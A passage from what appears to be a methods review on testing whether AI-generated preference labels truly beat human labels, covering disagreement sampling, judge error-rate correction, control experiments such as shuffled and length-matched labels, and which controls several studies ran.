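Collecting clean labels only on pairs where the human and AI labels disagree reduces the number needed to compare their accuracy, since pairs where they agree cannot affect the difference. That difference is d(2a − 1), where d is the disagreement rate and a is the share of disagreements in which the AI was right. With 400 disagreements, a has a standard error of 2.5 points when it is near one half. At Tao and Li's disagreement rate of 39.4%, the difference in accuracy then has a standard error of 2.0 points. Checking 400 pairs chosen at random would give a standard error of 3.1 points, and reaching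 2.0 points would take about 1,000 pairs.

A small clean set can also be used to correct for errors in a large number of AI verdicts. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses one to estimate how often a judge accepts good responses and how often it accepts bad ones, then accounts for both rates in a statistical test on a much larger unlabeled set. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. If it accepts 60% of a policy's responses, the true share of good ones is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 50%.

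This works only if the judge's error rates apply to the policy being tested. A judge that is biased toward one policy's style will accept more of that policy's bad responses, so developers need clean labels on each policy's output. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model separately.

Li and colleagues reduced preference leakage by using a held-out set to calibrate a GPT-4 judge's verdicts. The gap between how often the judge wrongly favored its students and how often it wrongly rejected them fell from 17.8 points to 7.3. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the responses raised it slightly.

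Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of clean labels needed by more than half.

### The tests and what each rules out

No single test separates a real gain from every kind of apparent one.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blind expert judgment of disagreements | AI labels seem better only because a model judge shares their errors | Whether better labels produce a better policy |
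| Random errors at the same accuracy | Any labels of that accuracy would have worked as well | Whether the judge shares the AI labeler's errors |
| Shuffled labels | The gain comes from the training procedure, not the labels | Whether the labels teach the right preferences |
| Length-matched comparisons | Longer responses explain the gain | Other biases, such as tone or format |
| Judge from another family | The gain depends on the labeler's own family style | Mistakes common to many models |
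| Learning curves | The gain comes only from lower variance | Whether a lasting gain is real or due to a shared bias |

The most direct test is blind expert judgment, in which experts see the two responses in random order without knowing which labeler chose which. One of Tao and Li's examples shows why a model's score is a poor substitute. A user asked which vegetables are healthiest. The AI labeler chose a response that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the person chose one that asked what the user meant by "health benefits". The gold reward model gave the list 6.82 and the clarifying question 3.25. The person may have labeled carelessly, or the gold reward model may score clarifying questions too low.

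Experts will not settle every case. Awuni and colleagues collected blind judgments on 400 pairs, and their two retained annotators agreed on only 266. If a third of the cases remain undecided, the standard error rises from 2.5 points to 3.1. Undecided cases also suggest that the choice of label mattered little for those pairs.

One test compares a policy trained on the AI's labels with one trained on equally accurate labels whose errors are random. If the first policy does better, the AI's mistakes are less harmful than random ones, as they were in Tao and Li's control. But a judge that shares the AI's mistakes will also rate the first policy higher, so the test needs human judges or clean labels.

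Shuffled labels agree with people half the time and contain no information about preferences. If training on them still improves a policy, the improvement comes from the procedure, for example from imitating sensible responses during fine-tuning. A baseline policy trained on shuffled labels should go through every training stage, including any fine-tuning on the responses marked as chosen.

Length-matched comparisons can hide real gains. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a length correction on machine-written summaries with human quality scores. Longer summaries tended to be better, with a correlation of 0.79 between length and score. The correction lowered the judge's success in finding the best summaries from 52% to 43%. Reporting results with and without the correction, as Lee and colleagues did, is safer. If only the uncorrected result shows a gain, experts can check whether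 the extra length was useful.

Learning curves can show whether learners trained on AI labels do better because those labels vary less. In the earlier example of variance and bias, the advantage of AI labels shrank as labels were added and disappeared at 64 labels per kind of comparison. An advantage that disappears as both datasets grow came from lower variance, though it is still a real benefit to a developer with few labels. An advantage that persists could mean that the AI labels are less biased than the human ones, or that the judge has the same bias as the AI labels. Measuring the same curve with a human judge would help separate these explanations.

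### Which tests the main studies ran

The table lists the most informative tests that each study's main experiments included or left out.

| Study | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Human judges; length correction | Expert judgment of label disagreements; shuffled labels |
| Dubois and colleagues | Human judges; random flips added to AI labels | Judges from outside the labeling pool |
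| Burns and colleagues | Learners trained on correct labels; different errors at the same rate on language tasks | Expert labels for the reward modeling task |
| Wen and colleagues | Random errors at the same accuracy; majority human labels | Human or outside judges for the chat assistants |
| Tao and Li | Random errors at the same accuracy; three gold reward models; GPT-4 as judge | Human judges; shuffled labels; length matching |
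| Afzali and colleagues | Two model families; several preference losses | Human judges; random errors at the same accuracy; shuffled labels; length matching |

Tao and Li varied the amount of data, but their results don't give a clean learning curve. Reducing the human-labeled share from a half to a sixteenth gave the labeler less data to learn from and also gave the policy more AI-labeled pairs to train on. Afzali and colleagues ran one version that held the policy's data fixed, which isolates the effect of the labeler's training. Neither experiment shows whether the lead over human labels shrinks as both sets of labels grow.

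Tao and Li also tested whether the policy was copying its labeler. For each prompt, they measured how similar each model's response was to the one people had chosen. The AI-trained policy's similarity scores correlated more strongly with the human-trained policy's (R² = 0.58) than with the tiny labeler's (R² = 0.49). They take this as evidence that the policy did more than imitate its labeler. But the two policies started from the same model, which was about ten times the labeler's size, so their responses would probably have been more alike anyway.

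Having experts judge the cases where AI and human labels disagree would add the most to these two studies, since both relied on models to judge quality. When the labels disagreed in Tao and Li's study, GPT-4 favored the AI's choice 46% of the time, close to the gold reward model's figure, but the two models could share a bias. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.67 per human label, 400 judgments would cost about $270, or about $2,700 if experts charged ten times as much.
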